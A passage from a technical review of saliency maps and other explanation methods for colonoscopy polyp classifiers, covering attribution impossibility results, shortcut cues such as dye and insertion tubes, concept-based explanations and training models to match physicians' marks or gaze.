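A saliency method that finds a planted cue may still miss natural ones. A grey square is easy to highlight because it is compact, conspicuous and always in the same place. A polyp classifier might instead depend on the sharpness of the whole picture or a slight colour cast from one brand of endoscope. A saliency map can only show locations, so it cannot identify cues like these, which have no specific location. Failure to find a planted cue is more informative. If researchers have confirmed that the classifier's score depends on the square and the method still misses it, the method is unlikely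 to find anything subtler.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that two mathematical properties, completeness and linearity, do not guarantee that a method shows what the model depends on. A method is complete if its values for all features add up to the difference between the model's output for the picture being explained and its average output over a set of baseline pictures. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the value it would have if its function were the entire model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties, but they still need such tests.

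Suppose a user wants to know whether the score would react to a small change in one feature, and decides by some rule based on that feature's value in the map. Let sensitivity be the chance that the rule detects a reaction, and specificity the chance that it correctly reports none, each for the least favourable model. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any such rule

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

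Tossing a coin achieves equality, so no rule is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

The theorem has two main conditions. The baseline must include feature values outside the range of the small change, and the family of possible models must be able to combine any behaviour near the picture with a wide choice of behaviour elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition.

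An example with a single feature, the amount of blue dye in a picture, shows why the theorem holds. Suppose two models each give this picture a score of 0.6 and average 0.2 over the baseline pictures. Completeness requires the dye's value to be the difference, 0.4, for both models, even if slightly less dye would leave the first model's score unchanged and sharply lower the second's. If the second model averaged 0.6 over the baseline instead, the dye's value would be zero, even though the model's score is sensitive to the dye.

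This is a worst-case result, and real training might never produce such models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested trained networks on three collections of small images. SHAP, Integrated Gradients and three simpler methods, including the plain gradient, were all close to guessing when identifying which pixels the output was sensitive to. The experiments changed one pixel at a time, whereas readers of a saliency map look at regions. The proof also covers groups of features, but the image experiments did not test them.

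The theorem does not cover Grad-CAM, which Bilodeau and colleagues do not discuss. Grad-CAM uses no baseline and discards negative values, so its map is not complete. In the earlier two-by-two comparison with HiResCAM, the score was 6 but Grad-CAM's values added up to 0.5. Grad-CAM can still fail to show what the model used, because it depends only on the activations and gradients for one picture. Two networks that share these at the chosen layer get the same map, even if removing the polyp would sharply lower one network's score and leave the other's unchanged.

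HiResCAM's guarantee does not conflict with the theorem either, because the guarantee concerns a linear last step, and Bilodeau and colleagues note that most methods give correct answers for linear models.

Their alternative is to query the model many times, changing the feature and recording the output each time. For a watermark of ten pixels and a model whose output cannot jump abruptly, they calculate that about 20,000 queries would detect a dependence more than 90% of the time without ever reporting a false one. This takes more computation than a saliency map, but it tests specifically whether the output depends on the feature.

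*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a different limit. When features are correlated, no complete ranking of them can be both faithful and stable across equally good models. If dye and polyps nearly always occur together, one training run may produce a classifier that relies on dye, and another may produce an equally accurate one that relies on polyps. A single ranking for both classifiers must misdescribe at least one. Arun and colleagues marked a method down if separately trained networks had dissimilar maps, but some of that dissimilarity may reflect real differences in what the networks used. The same applies to the large differences between checkpoints in the endoExplain audit.

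### A framework with four criteria

In 2026, Lago and colleagues proposed a scorecard for explanations in medical imaging that separates agreement and faithfulness and adds two other criteria. Evaluators assess them in this order:

| Criterion | Question | How to score a map |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the map stay similar when the picture changes slightly? | Add noise or rotate the picture, then compare the maps using SSIM, pixel differences or IoU |
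| Plausibility (agreement) | Does the map match expert marks? | Calculate IoU or a correlation with the marks |
| Fidelity (faithfulness) | Does the map reflect how the model reached its output? | Randomise weights, delete highlighted regions, or use a transparent model whose workings are known |
| Usefulness | Does the map help the physician? | Compare physicians' accuracy or speed with and without it |

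Lago and colleagues tested the first three criteria on a breast-lesion detector, using 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained one lesion. Because the images were synthetic, the researchers knew each lesion's exact position and could produce the same breast with and without it. They compared Eigen-CAM with Ablation-CAM. The maps varied noticeably with X-ray dose and rotation, even where the detector's accuracy was stable. Ablation-CAM scored higher on both plausibility and fidelity. Randomising layers changed both methods' maps and reduced the detector's accuracy. Masking the region highlighted by Ablation-CAM also reduced accuracy, but masking the region highlighted by Eigen-CAM had little effect.

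Lago and colleagues set no passing scores for their scorecard, leaving them to each application. They also did not test usefulness, which requires a study with physicians. Some of the scores need careful interpretation. A map that highlighted the same blob in the centre of every image would be perfectly consistent. In one of their examples of higher fidelity, deleting the highlighted region changed the map a great deal but left the detector's prediction unchanged, which an ordinary deletion test would count against the map.

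The order of the criteria is a more serious problem. Lago and colleagues want a method to pass consistency, plausibility and fidelity before physicians evaluate it. They put plausibility before fidelity so that evaluators can drop maps that make no sense to experts. But they also describe a flawed classifier that separates sick from healthy patients by information printed in the background. A map that highlights this information has high fidelity but low plausibility, so an evaluator who stopped at plausibility would discard the map that reveals the flaw. Their advice to assess the two criteria independently is safer than the fixed order.

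### One picture and four classifiers

A hypothetical example shows that a saliency map can agree with a physician's annotation without being faithful to the model, or the reverse. An image contains a 1,200-pixel polyp and, in a corner, a planted 400-pixel grey square. Four classifiers each score the image 0.9, and each would score it 0.1 without the evidence it relies on. In this example, blanking a region removes its evidence and has no other effect.

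| Evidence the classifier needs | Score with the polyp blanked | Score with the square blanked | What a faithful map highlights | IoU of that map with the polyp's outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The polyp | 0.1 | 0.9 | The polyp | 1 |
| The square | 0.9 | 0.1 | The square | 0 |
| Both together | 0.1 | 0.1 | Both | 0.75 |
| Either one | 0.9 | 0.9 | Both | 0.75 |

A map that covers exactly the polyp has an IoU of 1 for all four classifiers, because the calculation uses only the map and the outline. But that map is faithful only to the classifier that needs the polyp. The faithful map for the classifier that needs the square has an IoU of 0.

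The other two classifiers show why a single deletion is not enough. One needs both cues, so blanking the polyp lowers the score to 0.1, and a map of the polyp alone passes the deletion test even though it leaves out the square. The other needs only one cue, and either will do, so blanking the polyp changes nothing, and the same map fails even though the polyp by itself would produce the full score. Blanking each region separately and then both together distinguishes all four classifiers.

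## Why the right place is not the right reason

Even a perfectly faithful saliency map does not show whether the model relied on a sound cue (a feature that physicians would accept as evidence for the diagnosis) or on a shortcut. Either can lie on the polyp or away from it.

| Highlighted region | What the model relies on | Example | Overlap with the polyp's outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off the polyp | Shortcut | The endoscope's own tube at the edge of the picture | Low |
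| Off the polyp | Sound cue | Folds that converge on an invasive cancer | Low |
| On the polyp | Shortcut | Blue dye on the polyp's surface | High |
| On the polyp | Sound cue | The pattern of blood vessels on an adenoma | High |

An overlap score cannot distinguish the tube from the folds, or the dye from the blood vessels.

A highlight on the polyp is stronger evidence of a sound cue when the shortcuts in a dataset usually lie elsewhere. Suppose a classifier is equally likely to rely on a sound cue or a shortcut, and sound cues lie on the polyp 90% of the time. If shortcuts lie on the polyp only 20% of the time, a highlight there raises the probability of a sound cue from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or 82%. If they lie there 80% of the time, it rises only to 53%.

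### Shortcuts away from the polyp

A faithful map can show at a glance that a model relies on something plainly irrelevant. In Kvasir, a public collection of digestive tract images, some classes of images have a green box in the lower-left corner. Hicks and colleagues explain that the box shows the position and shape of the endoscope inside the bowel. If the box is more common in some classes than in others, it helps to predict the class, and a faithful map of a classifier that uses it would highlight that corner.

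Storås and colleagues found that their classifier, which separates normal from abnormal HyperKvasir images, had learned this cue. They grouped images by the internal features that contributed most to the classifier's answer. For normal images, these features included the green box and the endoscope's insertion tube. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, also report that insertion tubes appear mostly in HyperKvasir images without abnormal findings. One likely reason is that some normal images were taken with the endoscope's tip bent back, so they show its own tube.

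Tubes also caused problems for a small classifier that tells colitis (inflammation of the bowel) from polyps. Ramesh and Koneru (2025), in *A Multi-Modal Deep Learning Framework for Colorectal Pathology Diagnosis*, write that Grad-CAM was at times "confused by foreign objects like tubes". But if the map was faithful, the classifier was at fault, and Grad-CAM correctly showed that the classifier was responding to a tube. The paper shows one example, a polyp frame, and does not measure how often tubes changed the classifier's answer. The test set had only seven videos, and the classifier got five or six right, depending on the training run.

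Glare is harder to judge. The misplaced highlight on the missed rectal cancer in *Differences in regions of interest to identify deeply invasive colorectal cancers* seemed to lie on glare. The researchers searched all the images for diagnostic signs that endoscopists do not yet use. Glare was the only candidate, and it usually lay inside the lesion. The researchers warn against dismissing the model's regions as useless just because they differ from the experts'. That is reasonable in general, but glare depends heavily on the angle of the light. The test set also contained no shallow cancers, so it cannot show whether glare is more common on deep ones.

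Agreement studies can easily miss a shortcut that supports the answer "normal", because they score maps only on images with a polyp. Images without one have no mask to compare against. Suppose the model treats a tube as evidence for "normal". A tube next to a polyp may then lower the "polyp" score enough that the model misses the polyp. Grad-CAM sets negative evidence to zero, so its map for "polyp" could highlight the polyp perfectly and leave the tube unmarked.

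### Sound cues away from the polyp

A map that highlighted only the folds converging on a deeply invasive cancer would have an IoU near zero with the lesion's outline, even though the model would be using an established sign of deep invasion.

Other signs require a comparison between the polyp and its surroundings. In *Interpretable polyp classification via end-to-end Concept Bottleneck Models*, Ji, Feng and colleagues (2026) compiled 62 visual features from three established systems for classifying polyps. These include a colour similar to the surrounding lining for sessile serrated lesions, and a narrowing of the bowel for malignant lesions. A model cannot assess either from the lesion alone, so a faithful map might well extend beyond the outline.

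A highlight in a medically relevant place outside the lesion does not prove that the model is using a sound cue either. For example, the ridges of converging folds can reflect light, and the model might respond to the glare instead of the direction of the folds.

### Dye on the polyp

The clearest warning of a possible shortcut on the polyp comes from the classifier that Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco audited. They broke down its test results by the original HyperKvasir categories:

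| Category | Images | Classified as polyp |
|---|---|---|
| Dyed, lifted polyps | 149 | 146 (98%) |
| Ordinary polyps | 6 | 2 (33%) |
| Dyed resection margins | 147 | 18 (12%) |
| Other images without a polyp | 630 | 0 |

The classifier was right on 97.3% of all test images, but it recognised few ordinary polyps. All 18 of its false alarms were images of dyed resection margins. If the false alarms had fallen at random among the 777 images without a polyp, the chance of this would have been less than one in a trillion.

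In this dataset, dye helps a classifier predict whether an image shows a polyp. Half the test images in the two dyed categories show one (149 of 296), compared with only six of 636 in the remaining categories. A classifier that always predicted "no polyp" when it detected no dye would be wrong on less than 1% of the images in those remaining categories.

Dye alone cannot explain the results, however, because the classifier correctly rejected 129 of the 147 dyed margins. It may need dye together with something that distinguishes a polyp from the wound left after removal. A faithful map would then highlight both. If the dye lay on the polyp's own surface, the map could pass every overlap test, provided the physician's outline included the stained part. (The PolypGen rules exclude it.)

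The results show an association, and Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco did not isolate the cue. Dyed, lifted polyps also differ from ordinary ones in shape, because the injected fluid raises them. The classifier had also trained on very few ordinary polyps, so it may never have learned what they look like. The test set had only six ordinary polyps, so the 95% confidence interval for the classifier's 33% detection rate on them runs from about 4% to 78%. Its low scores on most of the 1,000 ordinary polyps in the audit suggest the weakness is real but do not establish its cause.

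A detector that relied on dye would be nearly useless during an examination. Endoscopists inject the dye after they have found a polyp and decided to remove it, so the detector would mainly find polyps they had already found.

### Glare on the polyp

Glare can also lie on the polyp. In *Understanding the effects of artifacts on automated polyp detection*, Kayser, Soberanis-Mukul and colleagues (2020) ran a polyp detector on 55,411 colonoscopy frames, each with a box around one polyp. A separate model marked glare, bubbles, blur and other image flaws. Glare appeared inside the box for 86.8% of all polyps but only 77.5% of the 13,438 that the detector missed. These figures imply that the detector missed about 22% of the polyps with glare and 41% of those without.

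The difference is large, but polyp size could explain at least part of it. Large polyps are usually easier to detect, and their larger boxes have more room for a patch of glare. Kayser and colleagues say that further work is needed to establish cause and effect.

It is also debatable whether glare is a shortcut in detection. A wet surface that bulges towards the camera often reflects light, so glare can be a real, if unreliable, sign of a raised growth. It is much less useful for characterisation, which means deciding whether the growth is benign, and can be a shortcut there.

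In early experiments for their 2025 study, Storås and colleagues found signs that their classifier reacted to bright reflections and to the black corners of the images. They cropped out the corners and adjusted the contrast to reduce the effect of the reflections.

### What the position leaves out

Even when a saliency map highlights the polyp and the model is using a sound cue, the map does not show which feature led the model to classify the polyp as benign or premalignant. An endoscopist considers the polyp's colour, blood vessels and surface pattern, which all occupy the same part of the image.

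Grad-CAM and HiResCAM lose this information when they add up the feature maps' contributions in each cell. For example, two classifiers might each have one feature map that responds to blood vessels and another that responds to colour. In a cell on the polyp, vessels contribute 3 and colour 1 in the first classifier, while vessels contribute 1 and colour 3 in the second. Both saliency maps show 4 in that cell. If the same happens in every cell, the saliency maps are identical, although the first classifier relies mainly on vessels and the second on colour.

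This is a bigger problem for characterisation than for detection. In detection, a highlight on the polyp at least rules out a cue elsewhere in the image. But most of the evidence for either diagnosis in characterisation is on the polyp, so the highlight can be in the right place even when the model's reason or diagnosis is wrong. One respondent in Hicks and colleagues' survey wrote of Grad-CAM that they "did not get an explanation". Hicks and colleagues take this to mean that highlighting the information used in a decision is not enough to explain it.

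Some possible cues have no particular position in the image. In Ji and colleagues' dataset, the images of serrated lesions measured 1,280 × 720 pixels and those of conventional and malignant polyps measured 1,920 × 1,080. Ji and colleagues resized them all to 512 × 512, which shrank the serrated images' width by a factor of 2.5 and the others' by 3.75. This could leave a difference in sharpness throughout the picture, and the different sizes may also reflect different equipment. Nobody has shown that the classifier used such a difference. If it did, the difference would also be present on the polyp, so a map that highlighted the polyp would look normal.

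### Editing the image

A more direct way to identify a cue is to change it and leave the rest of the image as it was. Storås and colleagues did this by cutting insertion tubes out of some images and pasting them into images without instruments. Accuracy on abnormal images fell from 94.3% to 78.3%, while accuracy on normal images rose from 94.9% to 96.7%. Both changes are consistent with a classifier that treats a tube as evidence that the bowel is normal.

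A pasted tube might also cover part of the abnormality, which would shift the answer in the same direction. Pasting a piece of ordinary bowel lining of the same shape into the same place would test this. If accuracy fell much less with the lining than with the tube, the tube itself would be responsible.

The same approach could settle the question about dye. Researchers could recolour the blue areas in pictures of dyed polyps to match the normal lining, and add a blue tint around ordinary polyps. If the classifier relies on the colour, its scores should fall for the dyed polyps and rise for the ordinary ones. If it relies on the raised shape, recolouring should make little difference. Testing an equally strong tint of another colour, such as green, would show whether any unusual colour has the same effect.

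Editing images can also test for cues that have no particular position in the image. To test the effect of image size in Ji and colleagues' dataset, researchers could first shrink the larger images to 1,280 × 720 and then resize all of them to 512 × 512. A drop in accuracy would suggest that the classifier had used the difference in sharpness. This edit would not remove other traces of the equipment, such as its colour balance.

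The edits have to look realistic, and each one tests only the cue that the researchers thought of.

### Comparing subgroups

Researchers can also look for shortcuts without altering any images. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* (2026), a review of shortcut learning, describes subgroup analysis as comparing a model's performance on parts of the data with its overall performance. The breakdown that revealed the dye problem is an example. It needed only the original category names, which Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco had kept when they merged dyed and ordinary polyps into one class.

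Most datasets do not record which images contain a tube, glare or a green box. Pahde and colleagues describe a way to find such images with less manual work. They take a few images with the cue and a few without it, and train a simple linear classifier to tell them apart from the activations in one layer of the network. This gives a direction h, which points from activations without the cue towards activations with it. For a new image x with activations a(x), the score is

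s(x) = h · a(x)

A high score means the image probably contains the cue. A person checks the highest-scoring images, corrects the labels and repeats the procedure. Pahde and colleagues used this method to find rulers in skin photographs and pacemakers in chest X-rays that earlier annotators had missed. In colonoscopy, researchers could use the labels to compare, for example, how often a classifier misses polyps with and without a tube in view.

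A subgroup comparison cannot by itself identify the cue, because the groups usually differ in more than one way. Kayser and colleagues' detector missed more polyps without glare, but those polyps may also have been smaller. Comparing polyps of similar size would rule out size as the explanation, but other differences could remain. Subgroup analysis is therefore most useful for choosing which edits to try.

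### Explanations based on concepts

Concept-based explanations try to name the concepts a model responds to, which are features that people can recognise, such as "polyp", "instrument" or "pale surface". *Artificial Intelligence for Colonoscopy*, a 2022 survey, shows an early example on Kvasir images in which the polyp is one concept and the shades of red and textures that make it up are others.

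Storås and colleagues compared two newer methods on their classifier of normal and abnormal images. In Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), researchers choose example images of a concept and compute a direction h like the one above. TCAV then measures how the class score y would change if the activations moved slightly in that direction:

TCAV score = share of images for which ∇y · h > 0

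Here ∇y is the gradient of the class score with respect to the activations. A TCAV score of 1 means the concept would raise the class score in every image, and 0 means it would raise it in none. A score near 0.5 suggests no consistent effect. Storås and colleagues repeated the calculation with 20 pairs of example sets. As they expected, the concept "polyp" scored 1 for abnormal images and 0 for normal ones. The concept "instrument" had no significant effect.

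The other method, Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), traces the score back through one feature map at a time. It produces a separate saliency map for each feature map, and a number for how much that feature map contributed to the answer. This keeps the information that Grad-CAM loses when it adds the feature maps together. For normal images, CRP showed that a feature map associated with instruments supported the answer "normal".

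The pasted tubes showed that CRP had correctly identified this cue and TCAV had missed it. Storås and colleagues suggest that TCAV's direction may not have represented the concept accurately. But CRP assumes that a single feature map represents a concept, which did not always hold. For bright white instruments, the most relevant feature maps did not represent instruments. CRP also revealed odd patterns that nobody had specified beforehand. The classifier associated instruments marked with the number 20 with abnormal images, and a feature map for black edges and text strongly supported an "abnormal" classification.

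When Storås and colleagues grouped the abnormal images by their most important features, dyed polyps formed a separate cluster. The gastroenterologists who reviewed the results saw this as a possible weakness, because software may treat a polyp as a different object once its appearance changes during a procedure. The cluster is consistent with the dye finding, but it came from a different network and does not show that dye caused any wrong answers.

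The five gastroenterologists disagreed about which explanations they wanted. Three were positive about the TCAV scores, but only two about the CRP maps. Several thought the extra information in the CRP maps could be a barrier in the clinic, where explanations have to be simple. One preferred Grad-CAM for finding abnormalities and CRP for characterising them, which matches what the two methods can show.

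### Building the concepts into the model

Ji and colleagues built the concepts into the classifier itself. Their network first converts an image into 62 numbers, one for each visual feature on their list. It then calculates the score for each type of polyp from these numbers alone:

score for type t = bₜ + Σ꜀ wₜ꜀ · a꜀

Here a꜀ is the value of concept c, wₜ꜀ is its weight for type t and bₜ is a constant. Each product wₜ꜀ · a꜀ is the exact amount that concept added to the score, so an endoscopist could see, for example, how much "pale whitish surface" contributed to "serrated lesion". In Ji and colleagues' examples, Grad-CAM maps of this model and of an ordinary classifier both highlighted the polyp, but the maps don't show which features the models used.

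The model performed about as well as the ordinary classifier. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, was 95.2%, compared with 95.0%. The dataset had 508 images from one hospital. Without patient identifiers, Ji and colleagues could not rule out that images of the same lesion appeared in both the training and test sets.

The exact arithmetic does not guarantee that the concepts measure what their names describe. BiomedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and their captions, estimated how well each image matched a description of each concept, and the network learned to approximate these estimates. No expert marked which features were present in the images. If BiomedCLIP gives brightly lit images high scores for "pale whitish surface", that concept may partly measure the lighting.

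High accuracy is not evidence that the names are right. When Ji and colleagues removed the training goal that tied the 62 numbers to the concepts, the F1 score was still 92.9%. In a version of the model with an F1 score of 93.8%, they also set each concept to zero in turn, and no single removal lowered the score by more than 0.8 percentage points. They interpret this as a sign that the model combines many features, as endoscopists do. It could also mean that many of the numbers carry the same information despite their different names.

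Researchers could use controlled edits to test whether each value measures what its name describes. If they make a polyp's surface paler and leave the rest of the image unchanged, the value for "pale whitish surface" should rise and the values for vessels and shape should stay about the same. They could also compare the values with endoscopists' own labels, as Ji and colleagues recommend.

### What maps are still good for

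Saliency maps have two advantages over these alternatives. They take little extra work, because Grad-CAM needs only one forward pass through the network, one partial backward pass and no new annotations. They also do not require anyone to suspect a particular cue beforehand. A researcher has to think of tubes before pasting them into images or choosing examples for TCAV, whereas a bright lower-left corner on a saliency map can draw attention to an unsuspected green box.

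Software can extend this search to thousands of images by grouping similar maps, so that people need to inspect only the unusual groups. Pahde and colleagues tried this on a classifier of skin cancer photographs. Maps of images with a black circle around the edge, left by the microscope, formed a distinct group, but maps of images with rulers did not. Pahde and colleagues found the rulers only when they grouped the images by the network's internal features.

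## Training models to match physicians' marks

Researchers can also use physicians' marks to train a model. They reward the model when its saliency map highlights the polyp or the area where an endoscopist looked, hoping it will then base its answer on that region.

### Adding a map penalty

Training adjusts a network's weights to make a number called the loss as small as possible. For an ordinary classifier, the loss is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Supervising the map adds a second term:

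loss = classification loss + λ · map penalty

The penalty grows as more of the map falls outside the marked region, and λ sets its weight relative to the loss on the labels. If λ is very large, training may improve the map but reduce accuracy. Researchers can also train on the penalty first and on the labels afterwards.

The best-known penalty comes from a 2017 method called "right for the right reasons". Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, write it, apart from its weight λ, as

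Σᵢⱼ m(i, j)² · (∂y/∂x(i, j))²

Here y is the model's output, x(i, j) is the value of a pixel, and m is 1 outside the marked region and 0 inside it. The penalty discourages y from changing steeply with any pixel outside the region, but doesn't restrict how the network uses pixels inside it.

A feature can have a large influence on the score even where the slope is shallow. Suppose an amount d of dye beside a polyp adds 1/(1 + e^(−10(d − 0.5))) to the score. At d = 1 the slope is only about 0.07, so a penalty on the slope is tiny, yet removing the dye would lower the score by 0.99. Ghitu and colleagues therefore penalise the steepest slope within a range of small changes to the irrelevant pixels. They report an average gain in accuracy of about six percentage points over earlier methods. In the dye example, their penalty would work only if the range included the steep part of the curve, around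 d = 0.5.

### Attention inside the polyp's box

Carlini and colleagues trained six vision transformers to classify polyps in the SUN video frames by shape, which helps endoscopists estimate cancer risk and choose a treatment. One task had two classes, raised and flat, and the other had three: raised on a stalk, raised without a stalk, and flat but slightly elevated.

The saliency map shows the summary token's attention weights in the last layer. Its values are rescaled to add up to 1, and those inside the polyp's box are then summed. The sum is the share of the map's total value that falls on the polyp, with the polyp marked by a box instead of an outline.

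Carlini and colleagues first train the network only to reduce the average share outside the box, with no shape labels and no classification layer. They then add that layer and train the whole network on the labels, without the penalty.

The table compares networks trained with and without the first stage. B and L stand for base and large models, and 16 and 32 are the widths of the image patches in pixels. The figures are averages over ten training runs.

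| Model | Share in the box, two classes | Accuracy, two classes | Share in the box, three classes | Accuracy, three classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.10 → 0.34 | 68.8% → 71.9% | 0.10 → 0.32 | 50.7% → 58.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | 0.09 → 0.75 | 71.4% → 68.8% | 0.08 → 0.73 | 56.9% → 57.5% |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.08 → 0.23 | 63.2% → 54.7% | 0.09 → 0.14 | 46.9% → 48.7% |
| ViT-L/32 | 0.05 → 0.41 | 71.2% → 61.4% | 0.06 → 0.18 | 48.3% → 49.9% |
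| DINOv2-B | 0.12 → 0.77 | 65.2% → 67.5% | 0.12 → 0.79 | 53.9% → 58.5% |
| DINOv2-L | 0.10 → 0.76 | 60.7% → 62.6% | 0.10 → 0.86 | 51.8% → 54.6% |

The share of saliency inside the physicians' box rose in all 12 comparisons, while accuracy rose in nine and fell in three. Carlini and colleagues mark five of the accuracy gains and two of the losses as statistically significant, and both of those losses were larger than any gain. On two classes, ViT-B/32 ended at 54.7% accuracy, about the same as the 54.5% it would have scored by calling every polyp raised.

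Accuracy did not reliably improve more when attention shifted more. The correlation between the two changes was only about 0.16 across the 12 comparisons. ViT-B/16 gained the most accuracy on three classes with about a third of its attention in the box, while ViT-L/16 moved three quarters of its attention there on two classes and lost accuracy.

The abstract nevertheless reports "consistent gains in both accuracy and lesion-focused attention". That fits the three-class task, where all six averages rose, but not the two-class task, where half fell. The body of the article acknowledges the losses and suggests that tightly focused attention conflicts with classification when the patches are coarse. Another possibility is that the network needs the surrounding bowel wall to estimate how far a polyp rises above it.

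The test set contained only ten polyps, two of them on a stalk. For three classes, it had 4,562 frames, an average of about 456 per polyp. The largest gain, 7.4 percentage points, amounts to about 338 frames, fewer than the average polyp supplied. The significance tests compare training runs that started from different random seeds but were all tested on the same ten polyps, so they measure how much the result varies with retraining, not how much it would vary with other polyps.

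It is also unclear how much of any gain came from the boxes, because the first stage gave the networks additional training on colonoscopy images. Repeating that stage with boxes taken from other frames would separate the two effects. When Carlini and colleagues left out the step that makes the map add up to 1, ViT-B/16's share in the box fell to 0.006 on three classes, but its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 53.0%. That rise is smaller than the typical spread between runs of the unsupervised model, so it is weak evidence that the additional training, rather than the boxes, improved accuracy.

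### A high score from a degenerate map

For comparison, Carlini and colleagues trained ViT-B/16 with Grad-CAM consistency, which rewards a network for producing similar Grad-CAM maps for a picture and an altered copy, such as a rotated one. The method does not use the polyp boxes, yet the share in the box reached 0.88 on both tasks. Accuracy fell from 68.8% to 66.5% on the two-class task and from 50.7% to 45.2% on the three-class task.

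Carlini and colleagues conclude that the network had learned a "degenerate attention pattern". The share of attention inside the box was the same to three decimal places in all ten runs, which would be surprising if each network had learned to find polyps. The average share on three classes was 0.875, and 87.5% of frames had more than half of the attention in the box. These two figures would match if almost every map lay either wholly inside the box or wholly outside it, which could happen if each map were a single bright spot in a fixed position.

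DINOv2-L's share of 0.86 on three classes is almost the same, and Carlini and colleagues count it as a success. The score alone doesn't show whether a network follows the polyp or has a degenerate map.

### Supervision with an endoscopist's gaze

Guo trained a classifier on the labels and one endoscopist's gaze maps together. The map penalty was the mean squared difference between the network's map and the gaze map:

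penalty = (1/NM) Σᵢⱼ (A_model(i, j) − A_gaze(i, j))²

N and M are the height and width of the maps. Unlike the box penalty, this penalty also increases when the network fails to highlight a place where the endoscopist looked.

The test set had 115 images, so the published accuracies convert easily into numbers of correct answers.

| Network | Correct without gaze | Correct with gaze | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
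| EfficientNet-b0 | 93 | 100 | +7 |
| EfficientNet-b1 | 99 | 100 | +1 |
| EfficientNet-b2 | 95 | 99 | +4 |
| ResNet18 | 98 | 96 | −2 |
| ResNet50 | 92 | 93 | +1 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 91 | 98 | +7 |

The article's main result, an accuracy of 86.96% for EfficientNet-b1, is an improvement of one correctly classified image. A gain of seven images is more substantial, but a standard paired test would find it significant at the 5% level only if gaze supervision had introduced at most one new error. Guo reports one result per network, without repeated training runs.

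One of the gains of seven images is uncertain, because a separate comparison of loss functions in the same article gives EfficientNet-b0 without gaze an accuracy of 86.09%, or 99 correct images. That would reduce its gain to one image. All six performance figures in that row match those for EfficientNet-b2 with gaze in the main comparison, so one of the rows may have been copied by mistake.

In the same comparison, EfficientNet-b0 trained only to match endoscopist gaze maps classified polyp types no better than chance (kappa 0.009).

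Guo shows example maps with and without gaze supervision and says that the supervised network focused more accurately on the lesion, but reports no IoU, correlation or other score for how well the maps agreed with the endoscopist's gaze on the test images. Any link between better-placed maps and better classification is therefore supported only by the examples.

*GazeRIB* (Kittisut, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test, on chest X-rays, of whether one person's gaze is enough. It recorded where eight radiologists and trainees looked as they read the same 80 X-rays. The researchers blacked out the areas a reader had not looked at, trained networks to grade lung disease from what remained, and tested them on 2,897 complete X-rays. Gaze from three or more readers raised the F1 score by 5.3 to 7.5 percentage points. Gaze from a single reader raised it by an average of 1.9 points, which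 was not significant.

On X-rays from two outside collections, training with one reader's gaze did not improve performance on average on the first and slightly reduced it on the second. Training with gaze from groups of readers helped on the first but made no significant difference on the second. The reader whose gaze had helped most on the original test ranked last of the eight on both outside collections. These results come from training on blacked-out images rather than penalising the networks' maps, and the comparison favoured gaze because the networks without it trained only their final layers. Kittisut and colleagues did not measure whether the networks' maps matched the readers' gaze either.

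### What a match means after training

When a model hasn't been trained to match physicians' marks, a highlight on the polyp can be evidence that the model uses a sound cue. In the earlier example, the highlight raised the probability of a sound cue from 50% to 82%. If training puts the highlight on the polyp 95% of the time, whichever cue the model uses, the probability stays at 50%. The training may also have made shortcuts rarer, and so raised the starting probability, but the highlight can no longer show whether it did.

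*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes this as a case of Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less informative once people optimise it directly. Testing on new images does not restore the lost evidence, just as it does not for the segmentation network trained on outlines.

A network can satisfy the penalty and still use the rest of the image. Carlini and colleagues applied the penalty only to the attention in their networks' last layer, and the patches' tokens have already exchanged information by then. If the polyp's token contains information about a tube in the corner, it can pass that information to the summary token. All the attention in the map then lies on the polyp, although the score depends on the tube.

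Guo's method leaves another loophole, because it supervises only the map for the predicted class. Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2024) explain in *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias* that a background cue can favour one class by lowering the scores of the others. If three polyp types each have a score of 1, each has a probability of 33%. If a tube lowers two of the scores to −1, the third type's probability rises to 79%, but its own score has not changed, so its map need not show the tube. Bassi and colleagues therefore penalise the background in the maps for all classes.

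Carlini and colleagues argue that supervision makes the map more useful as a sign of confidence. After supervision, the models classified frames with more than half of the attention in the box more accurately than other frames in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception was ViT-B/16 on three classes, the model with the largest gain in accuracy. The association was statistically significant in six of the 12 comparisons, but the test treated frames of the same polyp as independent.

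Even where the association was strong, a highlight on the polyp was only weak evidence that the classification was correct. After supervision, DINOv2-L placed more than half of its attention in the box in 88.2% of the three-class frames. It classified 58.8% of those frames correctly, compared with 54.6% of all frames. These figures imply that about 80% of its errors occurred with most of the attention on the polyp, so an endoscopist who relied on the map to catch errors would miss most of them.

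A saliency method not used in training can provide a somewhat more independent check. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* used plain gradients as the training map. Supervision improved agreement most clearly for other gradient-based maps, and less consistently for occlusion and SHAP.

### Whether supervision removes shortcuts

The main argument for supervision is that it may steer a model away from shortcuts. If a tube in the corner of the image predicts the label, penalizing saliency outside the polyp discourages the model from using the tube. Bassi and colleagues found strong support for this with a penalty on maps from layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the model's score back through every layer to the pixels.

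In one experiment, they added a shape to the background of dog photographs, using a different shape for each of three breeds. They then tested the classifiers on photographs with the same shapes, with no shapes, and with shapes assigned to the wrong breed. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Training | Same shapes | No shapes | Misleading shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
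| Penalty on relevance maps | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Grad-CAM supervision | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

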